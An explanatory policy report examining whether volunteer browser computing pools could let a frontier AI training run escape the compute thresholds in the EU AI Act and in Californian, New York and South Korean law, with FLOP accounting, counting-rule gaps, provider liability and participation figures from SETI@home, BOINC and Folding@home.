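# Could volunteer browser pools evade compute thresholds for frontier AI training?

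## Volunteer computing, training compute and the argument to be tested

Volunteer computing runs a project's calculations on devices whose owners donate spare capacity over the internet. The best-known projects used home computers to search radio-telescope recordings for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI@home) and to simulate how proteins fold (Folding@home). Training an AI model also takes a very large amount of arithmetic, and several laws and proposals attach duties to any model whose training took more than a set number of operations, called a compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training passes 10^25 operations.

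Regulators can enforce a compute threshold most easily when training happens in a few very large datacentres. If enough volunteers each lent a browser tab, a training run might pass the threshold without a cloud contract, a bulk order of chips or a site for an inspector to visit. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, raises the wider concern that many proposals for monitoring AI depend on internet training staying far behind the frontier, and that regulators might have to adapt quickly if it caught up. The analysis concerns small datacentres and individual consumers in general, and a pool of browser tabs is a narrower and more unusual case.

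### Counting the arithmetic

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP measures an amount of work, and FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures the speed of a machine or a pool of machines. A law-journal article, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, likens the amount to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed.

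Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that an NVIDIA A100, a datacentre chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s, performs about 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week. At that pace, one A100 would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP, and a thousand would need about a year.

A volunteer project that is slow by these standards can still accumulate a large total because it can run for decades. SETI@home ran at roughly 10^15 FLOP/s, about the rated speed of three A100s (the comparison favors the A100, since its rating is for low-precision arithmetic). *SETI@home* (Korpela, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) puts the project's lifetime total at roughly 6×10^23 FLOP. Proposed rules for AI also use both total compute and speed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which set thresholds. Their prohibitions start at between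 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP of training, and two of them also cap processing speed, at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP/s.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either of the two usual ways to estimate the FLOP used in a training run. One, based on the hardware, multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the fraction of that peak they achieved. A datacentre operator can get all four numbers from its own records, but in a volunteer pool they change by the minute.

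The other starts from the model. A language model takes in its training text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. For each token, the forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, uses every parameter in one multiplication and one addition, so 2 FLOP per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to correct the parameters, costs about twice as much, because it needs gradients for the inputs of each layer as well as for the parameters themselves. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, as the derivation in *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, sets out. For N parameters and D tokens:

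training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

In 2024, the startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens over the internet. Training a model of this size on that many tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 170 times as much compute, for example to train a model with 100 billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens.

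The rule is an approximation that leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. Attention takes more compute per token as passages get longer. *CWM* gives this compute as 6 × S × d × L per token, where S is the passage length in tokens, d the width of the model's layers and L their number. In a 10-billion-parameter model with 40 layers, a width of 4,000 and passages of 8,000 tokens, attention would add about 13 per cent to the rule's estimate. This hardly matters when the gap to the threshold is a factor of 170.

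### How a volunteer project works

In a volunteer computing project, a server divides a large job into small, independent pieces called work units. SETI@home's servers cut telescope recordings into slices about 107 seconds long and 10 kilohertz wide. Each volunteer installed a program that downloaded a work unit, analysed it, uploaded the result and fetched another. On Windows machines, the analysis typically took about nine minutes with the most common graphics-chip version of the program and a little over two hours on an ordinary processor. Because overheated chips made mistakes and some volunteers faked work to collect credit, the project sent each work unit to two computers and accepted the result only if they agreed. If they disagreed, it sent the unit to a third. This duplication halved the useful capacity until the team began to exempt machines with a good record, which Korpela and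 colleagues report reduced the loss to a few per cent.

Most volunteer projects run on BOINC, a software platform that grew out of the same Berkeley group. In *BOINC*, the platform's lead developer, Anderson (2019), describes a pool of anonymous, untrusted and very mixed machines that frequently join and leave. Such a pool suits work where the number of jobs finished matters more than how soon any one job is returned, but not work where the machines must send a great deal of data for each unit of computing. SETI@home fitted well because each slice of sky recording could be processed without waiting for the result of another.

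Volunteers in a browser pool don't have to install anything. They open a web page that delivers both the code and the work, and their device computes for as long as the page stays open. *DistML.js* (Hidaka, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) presents a library that trains neural networks this way, and notes that people could once join Folding@home itself through the Chrome browser. Almost any device can join with one click. Volunteers can leave just as easily, so researchers in this area worry about dwell time, the length of a visit to a page. The browser also limits the code's access to the machine. It runs the page in a sandbox, which prevents the page from tampering with the rest of the computer, and it offers only standard routes to the hardware: WebAssembly for fast code on the processor and WebGPU for the graphics chip. An installed client has fewer restrictions. It can start with the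 machine and run in the background for years, and it can be tuned to the hardware. SETI@home's team, with help from volunteers, produced dozens of versions to exploit particular processors and graphics chips.

### Why regulators chose training compute

Regulators want to identify the few models that might do large-scale harm, preferably before release. Capability tests measure the risk more directly, but they need a model to test, and nobody has agreed on a standard set. Training compute is a cruder measure but much easier to use. Scaling laws, which are measured relationships between training compute and a model's prediction error, link more compute to better models. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and a cloud company can check the figure from chip usage without seeing the developer's code or data. Training compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimate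 that renting the chips costs about $7 million for a 10^25 FLOP run and about $70 million for a 10^26 FLOP run, so a high threshold exempts students and small firms.

They recommend using a compute threshold as a first filter to select who gets a closer look, not as a measure of danger. This is because compute correlates only loosely with prediction error, error only loosely with capability, and capability only loosely with risk.

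Another advantage of compute thresholds, according to Heim and Koessler, is that they are hard to evade, since a developer who uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model. A browser pool would avoid this trade-off by using the full amount of compute where nobody is monitoring it. There may be little monitoring to evade anyway, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU and US thresholds, like the UK's voluntary scheme, have relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical check.

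### Three pools of machines

"Volunteer AI training" can mean training on any of three different pools of machines, and much of the confusion about browser pools comes from conflating them.

Volunteers contribute the least computing power through a browser, which uses an ordinary CPU's spare cycles only during a visit to the site. Home graphics cards running installed software contribute far more, because a graphics chip can do general arithmetic ten to a hundred times faster than a CPU. On Windows, which supplied 71 per cent of SETI@home's computing, graphics chips did about 86 per cent of the work, although many people remember the project as a screensaver that used idle CPU time.

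Datacentre chips spread over many sites have little in common with either. They are dedicated, professionally maintained machines with very fast links inside each site, and the leading companies already train on them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples of models trained across more than one datacentre.

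Evidence about one of these pools does not carry over to another. A speed record from home graphics cards does not show what a browser tab can do, and a successful run across several datacentres is little evidence about machines that drop out when somebody shuts a laptop. The type of work matters too. Kryś and colleagues warn against converting Folding@home's raw speed directly into AI training capacity, because protein simulation and model training load a machine in very different ways.

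The same paper proposes separate names for two arrangements that policy debate often conflates. In distributed training, one central organisation coordinates a run across distant sites, while in decentralised training a community contributes the computing and no central body coordinates it. According to the paper, no training protocol had yet become fully decentralised. A browser pool would not be either, because somebody has to run the page that hands out the work. For regulation, it is more useful to distinguish runs by who owns the machines, so decentralised training here means any run on computing that many independent parties contribute over the internet, whether or not someone coordinates it.

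### The evasion argument

Anderson counted more than 2 billion consumer desktops and laptops, with a combined peak of about 6×10^21 FLOP/s. He estimated the near-term potential of volunteer computing at hundreds of exaFLOP/s (an exaFLOP/s is 10^18 FLOP/s), after allowing for the share of people who might join and the hours their machines would be free. At 100 exaFLOP/s, a pool would perform 10^25 FLOP in 10^5 seconds, or about 28 hours.

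To get from that sum to a working evasion, six things have to be true:

1. **The rules would not count or reach such a run.** Either the legal definition of training compute leaves out work by scattered volunteers, or no person or company answers to the regulator for it.
2. **Volunteers can supply enough computing.** The pool has to reach the threshold's total within a useful time, after churn, duplicate checking and idle hours have taken their share.
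3. **Browsers can deliver it.** A device's capacity helps only if a web page can get at it and hold on to it.
4. **Training can be divided among such machines.** SETI@home's work units never depended on each other, whereas the parts of a training run must keep merging what they have learned. Low-communication methods, which let copies of a model train alone for many steps between merges, would have to work over home connections and on home hardware.
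5. **Monitoring would not notice.** This covers cloud customer checks and chip tracking, and also anything visible from outside, such as the web page, its traffic and the appeal for volunteers.
6. **The resulting model would be of the kind the threshold is meant to catch.** If 10^25 FLOP of volunteer computing produced a model well behind the frontier, the organisers would have slipped past a number and very little else.

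The argument needs all six. Even if a run falls outside the rules, as the first requires, it must also stay hidden, as the fifth requires, because regulators who notice it might close the loophole before training ends. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, under the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold, and can also adjust the threshold.

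Some of the premises are also hard to satisfy together. Organisers who need more compute must recruit more people, and a public appeal to millions is hard to keep secret. They could run a smaller pool for longer, but Heim and Koessler found that the compute used to train notable models had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, by the time a three-year run reached today's threshold, notable models would be using about 64 times as much compute as they do now.

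## What the thresholds count, and whether spreading a run escapes them

A training run can evade a compute threshold in three ways. The rule may not apply to the run. The rule may apply, but the developer may undercount the compute used. Or the run may clearly exceed the threshold, but the regulator never learns of it.

If the rule does not apply to a browser pool, its organisers can recruit in public without breaking the law. If it does apply and they only hope that nobody finds out, they are in breach once they pass the threshold and ignore the duties that come with it, and their appeal for volunteers is evidence against them. The first premise of the evasion argument concerns what the rules cover and how they count compute, so their wording largely settles it, while the chance of being found out depends on monitoring.

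### The thresholds in December 2026

| Rule | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP, plus ministerial criteria | In force since January 2026 |
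| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations for a model; 10^20 per second for a computing site | Revoked in January 2025 |

The EU kept its threshold at 10^25 when a package called the Digital Omnibus changed the AI Act in July 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists later deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on apps that make fake nude images among the changes. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, shows the original threshold with no mark of an amendment. The threshold could still change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that put a review of it among the Commission's priorities for the year.

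A volunteer project would face lighter EU duties long before its training reached 10^25 FLOP. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose once its training passes 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider must then produce technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, though free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty. INTELLECT-1, at about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, falls just short of 10^23. SETI@home's lifetime total would have passed it if the same computation had gone into training a language model.

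California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers foundation models, meaning models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Anyone who trains a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has many more duties. The state's technology department must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change these definitions. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* includes among the criteria whether outsiders can verify who falls under the law, which would be harder for a scattered run than for one in a datacentre.

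New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the original also had a cost test, which limited it to models whose computing had cost more than $100 million. That test could have exempted a project that ran on donated computing, unless the law valued donated time at market rates. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no cost test and uses California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word.

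South Korea's threshold came into force with the rest of its AI Basic Act (International Trade Administration, *South Korea AI Basic Act*), but a system trained with 10^26 FLOP may not be covered. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* summarises a draft decree under which a system must also meet criteria that the science minister publishes, based on the state of the technology and the degree of risk. Operators of covered systems may need a risk management plan and measures to protect users, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). In August 2026 the ministry was still drafting its notice on how to carry out these duties, and BSA, a software industry association, asked it to hold the notice back until a wider reform of the Act was complete (*Opinion on the Proposed Notice on Fulfilling AI Safety Obligations*, 2026).

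In the United States, federal policy threatens the state thresholds. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that an executive order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The lawyers Pozza, Scott and White think the RAISE Act is in tension with the administration's push for a single federal law. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the state laws stand until a court or Congress displaces them, and SB 53 has a clause that gives way to federal law if that happens. The state thresholds would then no longer bind any developer, so nobody would need a browser pool to avoid them.

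Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a federal bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. It has not become law. According to *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, in the magazine Reason (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. A ban based on traits rather than compute applies to a system wherever its makers trained it.

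### What goes into the total

The EU has the most detailed counting rules. The European Commission's general principle is that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Any compute that directly updates the parameters counts, including the main training run, fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own attempts. Compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training material that another model has generated, also counts if the data is not publicly accessible. A developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute used to generate all 100.

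The two state laws list fewer activities. They count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but neither mentions synthetic data. Both count integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer could not reduce the total by switching to integer arithmetic. The EU's threshold refers only to floating-point operations, though the Commission wants all of these counted equally, regardless of precision.

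None of these rules depends on where the machines are or who owns them. The Commission's hardware formula allows for a mix of machines that changes over time. A provider with several types of chip uses a weighted average of their peak speeds, and one whose number of chips varies calculates each period separately and adds up the results. Doing this for millions of laptops would be tedious, but the coordinator can use the other method, which needs only the numbers of parameters and tokens.

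A more promising argument, though it fails under the guidelines, is that each replica (a copy of the model that trains alone between merges) is a separate small model. When a developer creates a model by merging or averaging weights (the trained values of the parameters), the compute behind all the combined weights counts towards the total. If 100 replicas use 2 × 10^23 FLOP each, every one is far below the threshold, but the total is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The state laws have no special rule on merging, but it would be odd to describe replicas that keep exchanging what they have learned as separate training runs.

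The guidelines leave unclear whether a volunteer project's duplicate checks count. If every piece of a training run went to two machines, the hardware-based estimate would be twice the one based on parameters and tokens. Counting the lower figure seems the better reading, because a duplicate result adds nothing to the model's capabilities and the Commission already excludes some repeated calculations that developers do to save memory. On that reading, a pool could use 2 × 10^25 FLOP on a model that counts as 10^25, but this is hardly an evasion when half of that compute only repeats the other half.

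Under the guidelines, a provider may report an estimate it honestly believes to be accurate to within 30 per cent, so it could report slightly less than 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was as high as 1.3 × 10^25. It can also make larger exclusions by leaving out the compute used to train the parent model in distillation, where a new model learns to imitate an existing one, and the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. A volunteer project that generated training text in browser tabs and posted all of it online could therefore lawfully leave that work out of its total. A company with a datacentre could do the same, so spreading a run across many machines does not widen these gaps in the counting rules.

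Dividing the run among successive developers works better than dividing it among machines. Suppose one group trains a model with 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes it, and an unconnected group trains it further with 0.2 × 10^25. The finished model has used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the EU threshold. But the Commission normally treats someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and this one uses 22 per cent. The first group therefore stayed below the threshold, and the second is probably not a provider. However, the one-third rule is only indicative, and the Commission could still designate the model as a systemic risk on other grounds. If the two groups were working together, the added training could also count as done on behalf of the original provider, which would make it part of the same model's development.

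The state laws have a similar weakness. Whether a model is a frontier model depends on the total computing used to train it, but a person is a frontier developer only if that person "has used, or intends to use" as much computing as the threshold requires. If two independent groups each used 6 × 10^25 operations to train the same model, the result would be a frontier model, but on a literal reading neither group would be a frontier developer.

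### Rules about models and rules about computing sites

The belief that spreading a run escapes the rules makes more sense for rules about computing sites. The best-known example is Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definitions, the order required reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It also required reports on any computing cluster in a single datacentre that was connected by a network of more than 100 gigabits per second and had a theoretical peak speed of 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

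The order listed its tests for models and clusters as separate items. The item on models had no condition about where the training took place, so the text did not limit coverage to models from very large datacentres.

A pool running at 100 exaFLOP/s, the low end of what Anderson thought volunteer computing might reach, would have had exactly the speed set in the cluster test. That is also the rated speed of about 100,000 H100s, NVIDIA's successor to the A100. But nobody would have had to report the pool as a cluster, because its machines would be in millions of homes and a home connection of 100 megabits per second is a thousand times slower than the order required. Spreading out the machines would not have avoided the model test, since at that speed the pool would pass 10^26 operations in about 12 days. An unincorporated group might still have avoided the duty to report models because of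 its legal form, since that duty applied to "companies", whereas the duty to report clusters extended to individuals and other organisations.

Site rules help a regulator because a datacentre's owner knows how many chips are in the building and can report them before a training run starts. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have built on this. According to LegiPlex's summary, it required anyone operating a computing cluster to have written policies for certain customers' use of it. In a browser pool, each volunteer owns one small machine and has no customers, so a rule for cluster operators would apply to nobody.

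A site rule can be written more broadly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require registration of chip clusters more powerful than 16 H100s. A cluster small enough to avoid registration would need at least about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, even running at its full rated speed. The draft treaty counts chips as one cluster if they are networked to work together, even if they are in different places. A pool of home graphics cards could fall under that definition. A pool of ordinary laptop processors might not, because the registration rules concern AI chips, but the training cap would still apply.

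The four compute thresholds now in law, in the EU, California, New York and South Korea, apply to the model or the AI system. A volunteer pool would escape a test for computing clusters like the one in Executive Order 14110, but that test has had no force since January 2025.

### Five million volunteers and a coordinator

Suppose a non-profit recruits 5 million volunteers through a web page, trains a language model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and posts the weights for anyone to download. Who is responsible for the model? The average volunteer contributed 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP, which a single A100 could do in about two hours at its rated speed.

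Under the EU's AI Act, the duties fall on the provider, meaning the person or body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges. The European Commission's guidelines cover a similar arrangement, in which a collaborative or consortium has various individuals or organisations develop a model for it and then releases the model. The provider is then usually the coordinator, though it might be the collaborative itself. The volunteers release nothing under their own names, so they are very unlikely to be providers. The website that hosts the download does not replace whoever developed and uploaded the model as the provider.

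Moving the non-profit abroad would not exempt it from the Act, which applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Releasing the model as open source would not help much either, because the exemption for open-source models ends when a model is classed as a systemic risk.

The Act covers models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", even if they are free. The coordinator's best argument is that a hobby project with no sponsors, advertising or paid services has no commercial activity. The Commission's guidelines give a first upload to a public repository as an example of placing a model on the market, without mentioning the uploader's business. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act, so the question remains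 open. The argument doesn't depend on spreading the run across browsers, because a hobbyist training in a datacentre could make it too.

If the Act does apply, complying with it is awkward for a browser pool. Providers should estimate their training compute before the main run begins, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass 10^25 FLOP. The Act's drafters assumed that developers could know this in advance, because large training runs are planned and have computing allocated at the start. A volunteer project has no such allocation, since it cannot know how many people will take part, but it can still base an estimate on the size of the model it plans to train and the number of tokens. A coordinator that expects to stay below the threshold still has to track the total and notify the Commission if that expectation changes.

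Security is a harder problem. Providers of models with systemic risk must adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure. Here the infrastructure is 5 million computers owned by strangers, many of them handling parts of the unfinished model. The coordinator could argue that secrecy matters less for weights it intends to publish, but it would still have to protect the model against tampering. A project that used volunteers to avoid the EU's rules might still be covered by them, and be less able to comply than an ordinary company. The maximum fine for a project with little or no turnover would be €15 million.

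The American state laws would not apply at 1.2 × 10^25 operations, but they could if the same project grew past 10^26. Both laws define a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training" of one. The coordinator would fit this definition, since it would have used the volunteers' computing in the ordinary sense of "used", and neither law requires it to own the machines. A single volunteer, who supplied perhaps 2 × 10^19 operations, would have used far less than the threshold amount.

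Spreading the run gives New York a stronger claim over it. The New York State Senate's text applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A company that trains in a Texas datacentre and keeps its model out of New York might fall outside the law. With 5 million volunteers, some would almost certainly be in New York, and the coordinator would have to argue that their computing did not count as developing the model. The law exempts accredited New York colleges doing academic research, so a university in the state could run such a project without these duties.

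Under these laws, the non-profit would have to publish a short report before releasing the model, listing a contact address, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. It could not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and it would have to report serious safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The more demanding duties, such as publishing a safety framework and regularly sending the state summaries of risks from internal use, apply only to large frontier developers. So do the civil penalties for breaking the reporting and transparency rules, which reach $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York.

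A small organisation therefore gains very little by evading the state thresholds. A rich company would gain more, but it could not avoid the revenue test by setting up a small non-profit to run the pool, because the test includes affiliates, such as organisations the company controls.

The law firm Shin & Kim summarises the definition of an AI developer in South Korea's law as someone who develops and provides AI. That description also fits a coordinator that publishes a model far better than a volunteer who lends a processor.

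### The same project without a coordinator

A browser pool always has someone who runs its page, and that person or company is the obvious candidate for provider. A leaderless case would be one where volunteers install open-source software, their machines pass work directly to one another, and an anonymous account eventually posts the weights.

Spreading a run across volunteers' browsers does not change the count, so a model trained this way with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP is still over the EU's threshold. It is harder to identify who must comply. The Commission's guidelines allow the collaborative itself to be the provider, and the Act's definition covers any "other body" as well as people and companies. It is doubtful that 5 million strangers running the same program count as a body, and a regulator would struggle to contact them. The anonymous uploader is a better candidate if they also developed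 the model or had it developed. If they only copied the finished weights from the network, the definition does not clearly fit.

When a business builds someone else's model into a product for the EU market, the original developer normally remains the model's provider. The business becomes the provider if the developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU, or if the business modifies the model heavily enough to pass the one-third test. The guidelines have no rule for a model whose developer nobody can identify. An unidentified developer is also a problem when the Commission designates a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities or impact, because the provider's duties begin when the provider is informed of the decision.

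New York's law goes further than the others by defining a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so the state could argue that the volunteers are jointly a frontier developer. California's act does not itself define a person. In both states, though, whoever launched the run may be a frontier developer for having initiated the training, even if they then left it running without them, as long as they used or intended to use enough computing. But with little or no revenue, neither the group nor the person who launched the run would face the civil penalties that the two laws reserve for large developers.

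The argument that the rules would not reach a volunteer run is therefore strongest when the run has no organiser, because a duty exists but nobody clearly holds it. Lawmakers could partly fix this by making the first commercial provider of such a model responsible for it.

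## What volunteer computing has supplied: speed, turnover and unequal machines

Anderson's estimate that volunteers could supply hundreds of exaFLOP/s depends on how many people might join. He reports that about 700,000 devices were already taking part in volunteer projects of all kinds, and together they averaged 93 petaFLOP/s (a petaFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s, a thousandth of an exaFLOP/s). Even 100 exaFLOP/s, the low end of his estimate, is about a thousand times more.

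Most of the gap comes from participation. Anderson cites studies in which 5 to 10 per cent of people who learned about volunteer computing took part. But 700,000 devices is about 0.035 per cent of the 2 billion home computers he counted, so either very few people learn about it or the studies overstated participation. In *The Computational and Storage Potential of Volunteer Computing* (2006), Anderson and Fedak put the share at about 0.1 per cent and thought that more projects and better marketing could raise it ten- or a hundredfold. By the time of Anderson's later paper, the share had fallen by about two-thirds.

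The rest of the gap comes from how much each machine delivers. Anderson gives current home computers a peak speed of about 3 teraFLOP/s (3 × 10^12 FLOP/s) and assumes they are available 60 per cent of the time. On those figures, 700,000 devices should have averaged about 1.3 exaFLOP/s, 14 times their actual average. Some of the devices were older or slower than current models, and real programs rarely get near a chip's peak speed.

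These volunteers had all installed a program, so their record is a generous test of the second premise. A browser pool would have less access to each machine and probably need more people to reach the same speed.

### Fewer machines, but faster ones

| Pool | Date | Active machines | Speed (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SETI@home | 2006 | 350,000 computers | 1 × 10^14 |
| SETI@home | 2020 | 140,000 computers | 6 × 10^14 |
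| Volunteer projects, mostly on BOINC | 2011 | 800,000 computers | 1.4 × 10^16 |
| All volunteer projects | 2018 | 700,000 devices | 9.3 × 10^16 |
| BOINC | November 2021 | 136,000 computers | 2 × 10^16 |
| Folding@home, 50-day count | 25 March 2020 | 436,000 graphics cards, 4.6 million processor cores | 7.7 × 10^17 (published as 1.55 × 10^18) |
| Folding@home, three-day count | 2020 peak | 280,000 graphics cards, 4.8 million processor cores | about 5 × 10^17 (published as 1.01 × 10^18) |

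SETI@home launched in May 1999, and about a year of worldwide media coverage brought it to a peak of roughly a million active participants. Participation then declined gradually, according to Korpela and colleagues, although the organizers set up message boards, teams and public rankings to keep people interested. The rankings led some volunteers to buy powerful computers with several graphics chips just to run SETI@home.

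Between 2006 and 2020, SETI@home's number of active computers fell by 60 per cent while its speed rose sixfold. The average computer therefore contributed about 15 times as much by the end, largely because the project began to use graphics chips in about 2010. SETI@home stopped sending out work in 2020.

These speeds are too low to account for SETI@home's lifetime total of 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Even at its 2020 speed for all 14 years, it would have performed only about 2.6 × 10^23. The pool may have been faster at some point in between, since the same paper also gives its speed as roughly 10^15 FLOP/s. The total is probably reliable only to within a factor of two or three, but an error of that size would not bring it near 10^25 FLOP.

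BOINC shows a similar shift towards fewer but faster computers. *The Limits of Volunteer Computing* (Anderson, 2011) reported 500,000 volunteers with 800,000 computers, running at 14 petaFLOP/s. By November 2021, BOINC had about 34,000 active volunteers with 136,000 computers, averaging 20 petaFLOP/s. Better hardware had made up for the loss of about five-sixths of the computers, but total speed had risen by only about 40% in a decade.

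Individual projects can shrink faster. Rosetta@home, a BOINC project that predicts protein structures, had about 55,000 active computers in September 2020, during the pandemic, and ran at 488 teraFLOP/s. A later count gives 23,000 computers and 69 teraFLOP/s. Of the roughly 4.5 million computers that had ever joined, only about one in 200 was still active.

### Folding@home's surge in 2020

Folding@home had about 30,000 devices at the start of 2020. According to Folding@home's *2020 in review, and happy new year 2021!*, more than 400,000 others joined within two weeks of the announcement of its first coronavirus simulations. Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues (2021) report in *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* that the total passed a million in under three months. They think the project appealed to people who felt helpless and wanted to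 do something. An AI project would need some other reason for a million people to join that quickly.

Folding@home's published speed was about 90 petaFLOP/s in late 2019, according to a volunteer in *Over 2 exaflops!*, a thread on the project's forum. *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale* (Shilov, 2020) reproduces project figures showing about 1.55 exaFLOP/s on 25 March 2020. The published speed reached 2.43 exaFLOP/s by 12 April. Another volunteer briefly saw 2.6 exaFLOP/s, and a later post in the thread reports a fall to 2.19 exaFLOP/s, which its writer attributed to warmer weather.

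These speeds are in "x86-equivalent" FLOP/s, which makes them about twice the actual speeds. A graphics chip can do some operations in one step that take an ordinary (x86) processor several, and Folding@home counts the larger number. Zimmerman and colleagues assume that each graphics card performs 1.67 teraFLOP/s, which they convert to 3.53 x86-equivalent teraFLOP/s. Without this conversion, the speed on 25 March was 0.77 exaFLOP/s, and the April figure falls from 2.43 to about 1.2 exaFLOP/s.

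The unconverted speed is fairer to compare with a compute threshold, because training consists mostly of multiplications and additions, which don't gain from the conversion. At 1.2 exaFLOP/s, a pool would take about three months to perform 10^25 FLOP if it kept all its volunteers and training could use their machines fully.

### Machines that had already left

Folding@home's statistics page counted every processor and graphics card that had returned a work unit in the previous 50 days. It multiplied these counts by an assumed speed for each type of device. If a volunteer returned one work unit in early March and then deleted the program, their device would still have been counted in mid-April.

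The page could also count the same machine repeatedly. One volunteer in the *Over 2 exaflops!* thread had one computer and restarted the program by hand after each reboot. The project's records showed 13 active clients for this volunteer over 50 days and three over the previous week. Users in another thread, *Statistics (not the usual...)*, pointed out that many machines did not run all day and that some very large contributors had joined and left within the month.

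Zimmerman and colleagues explain that active machines are hard to count exactly because a volunteer's machine contacts the servers only at the beginning and end of a work unit, which can take from tens of minutes to a few days. In between, the servers cannot detect whether the machine is computing or switched off. The website used a longer window for "historical reasons", but in their paper the team counted only devices that had taken part during a three-day window. This gave about 280,000 graphics cards and 4.8 million processor cores at the peak, with a combined speed of 1.01 exaFLOP/s.

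The 50-day count for 25 March was 435,563 graphics cards and 4.63 million cores. That is many more cards than in the three-day count but slightly fewer cores, which is odd for a longer window. The likely reason is that the counts come from different dates. Folding@home was still growing on 25 March, so if its peak came later, a three-day count could include more cores.

It is better to compare the two published peaks. At the speeds Zimmerman and colleagues assume for each device, a pool would need about 660,000 graphics cards to reach 2.43 exaFLOP/s, but they counted 280,000. So even at the height of the surge, probably fewer than half of the cards behind the headline figure were active in a given three days.

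A change in the statistics page can also look like a change in the pool. A post in *F@H OS Stats*, another forum thread, records that when the page switched to a new format overnight, the reported speed jumped from 47 to 474 petaFLOP/s and the number of processor cores rose ninefold. So many machines are unlikely to have joined in one night, and a new way of counting probably explains most of the increase. Comparisons between Folding@home's speed before the surge and at the peak may therefore be misleading.

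### How little came from ordinary processors

Kryś and colleagues attribute about 94 per cent of Folding@home's peak speed to graphics cards, and the assumptions in the project's own paper give the same figure. Its 280,000 cards, at 3.53 teraFLOP/s each, supply 0.99 exaFLOP/s, and its 4.8 million processor cores, at 0.0127 teraFLOP/s each, supply 0.06 exaFLOP/s. The total is slightly above the published 1.01 exaFLOP/s because the number of cards is rounded. Without the x86 conversion, the cards' share is still about 88 per cent.

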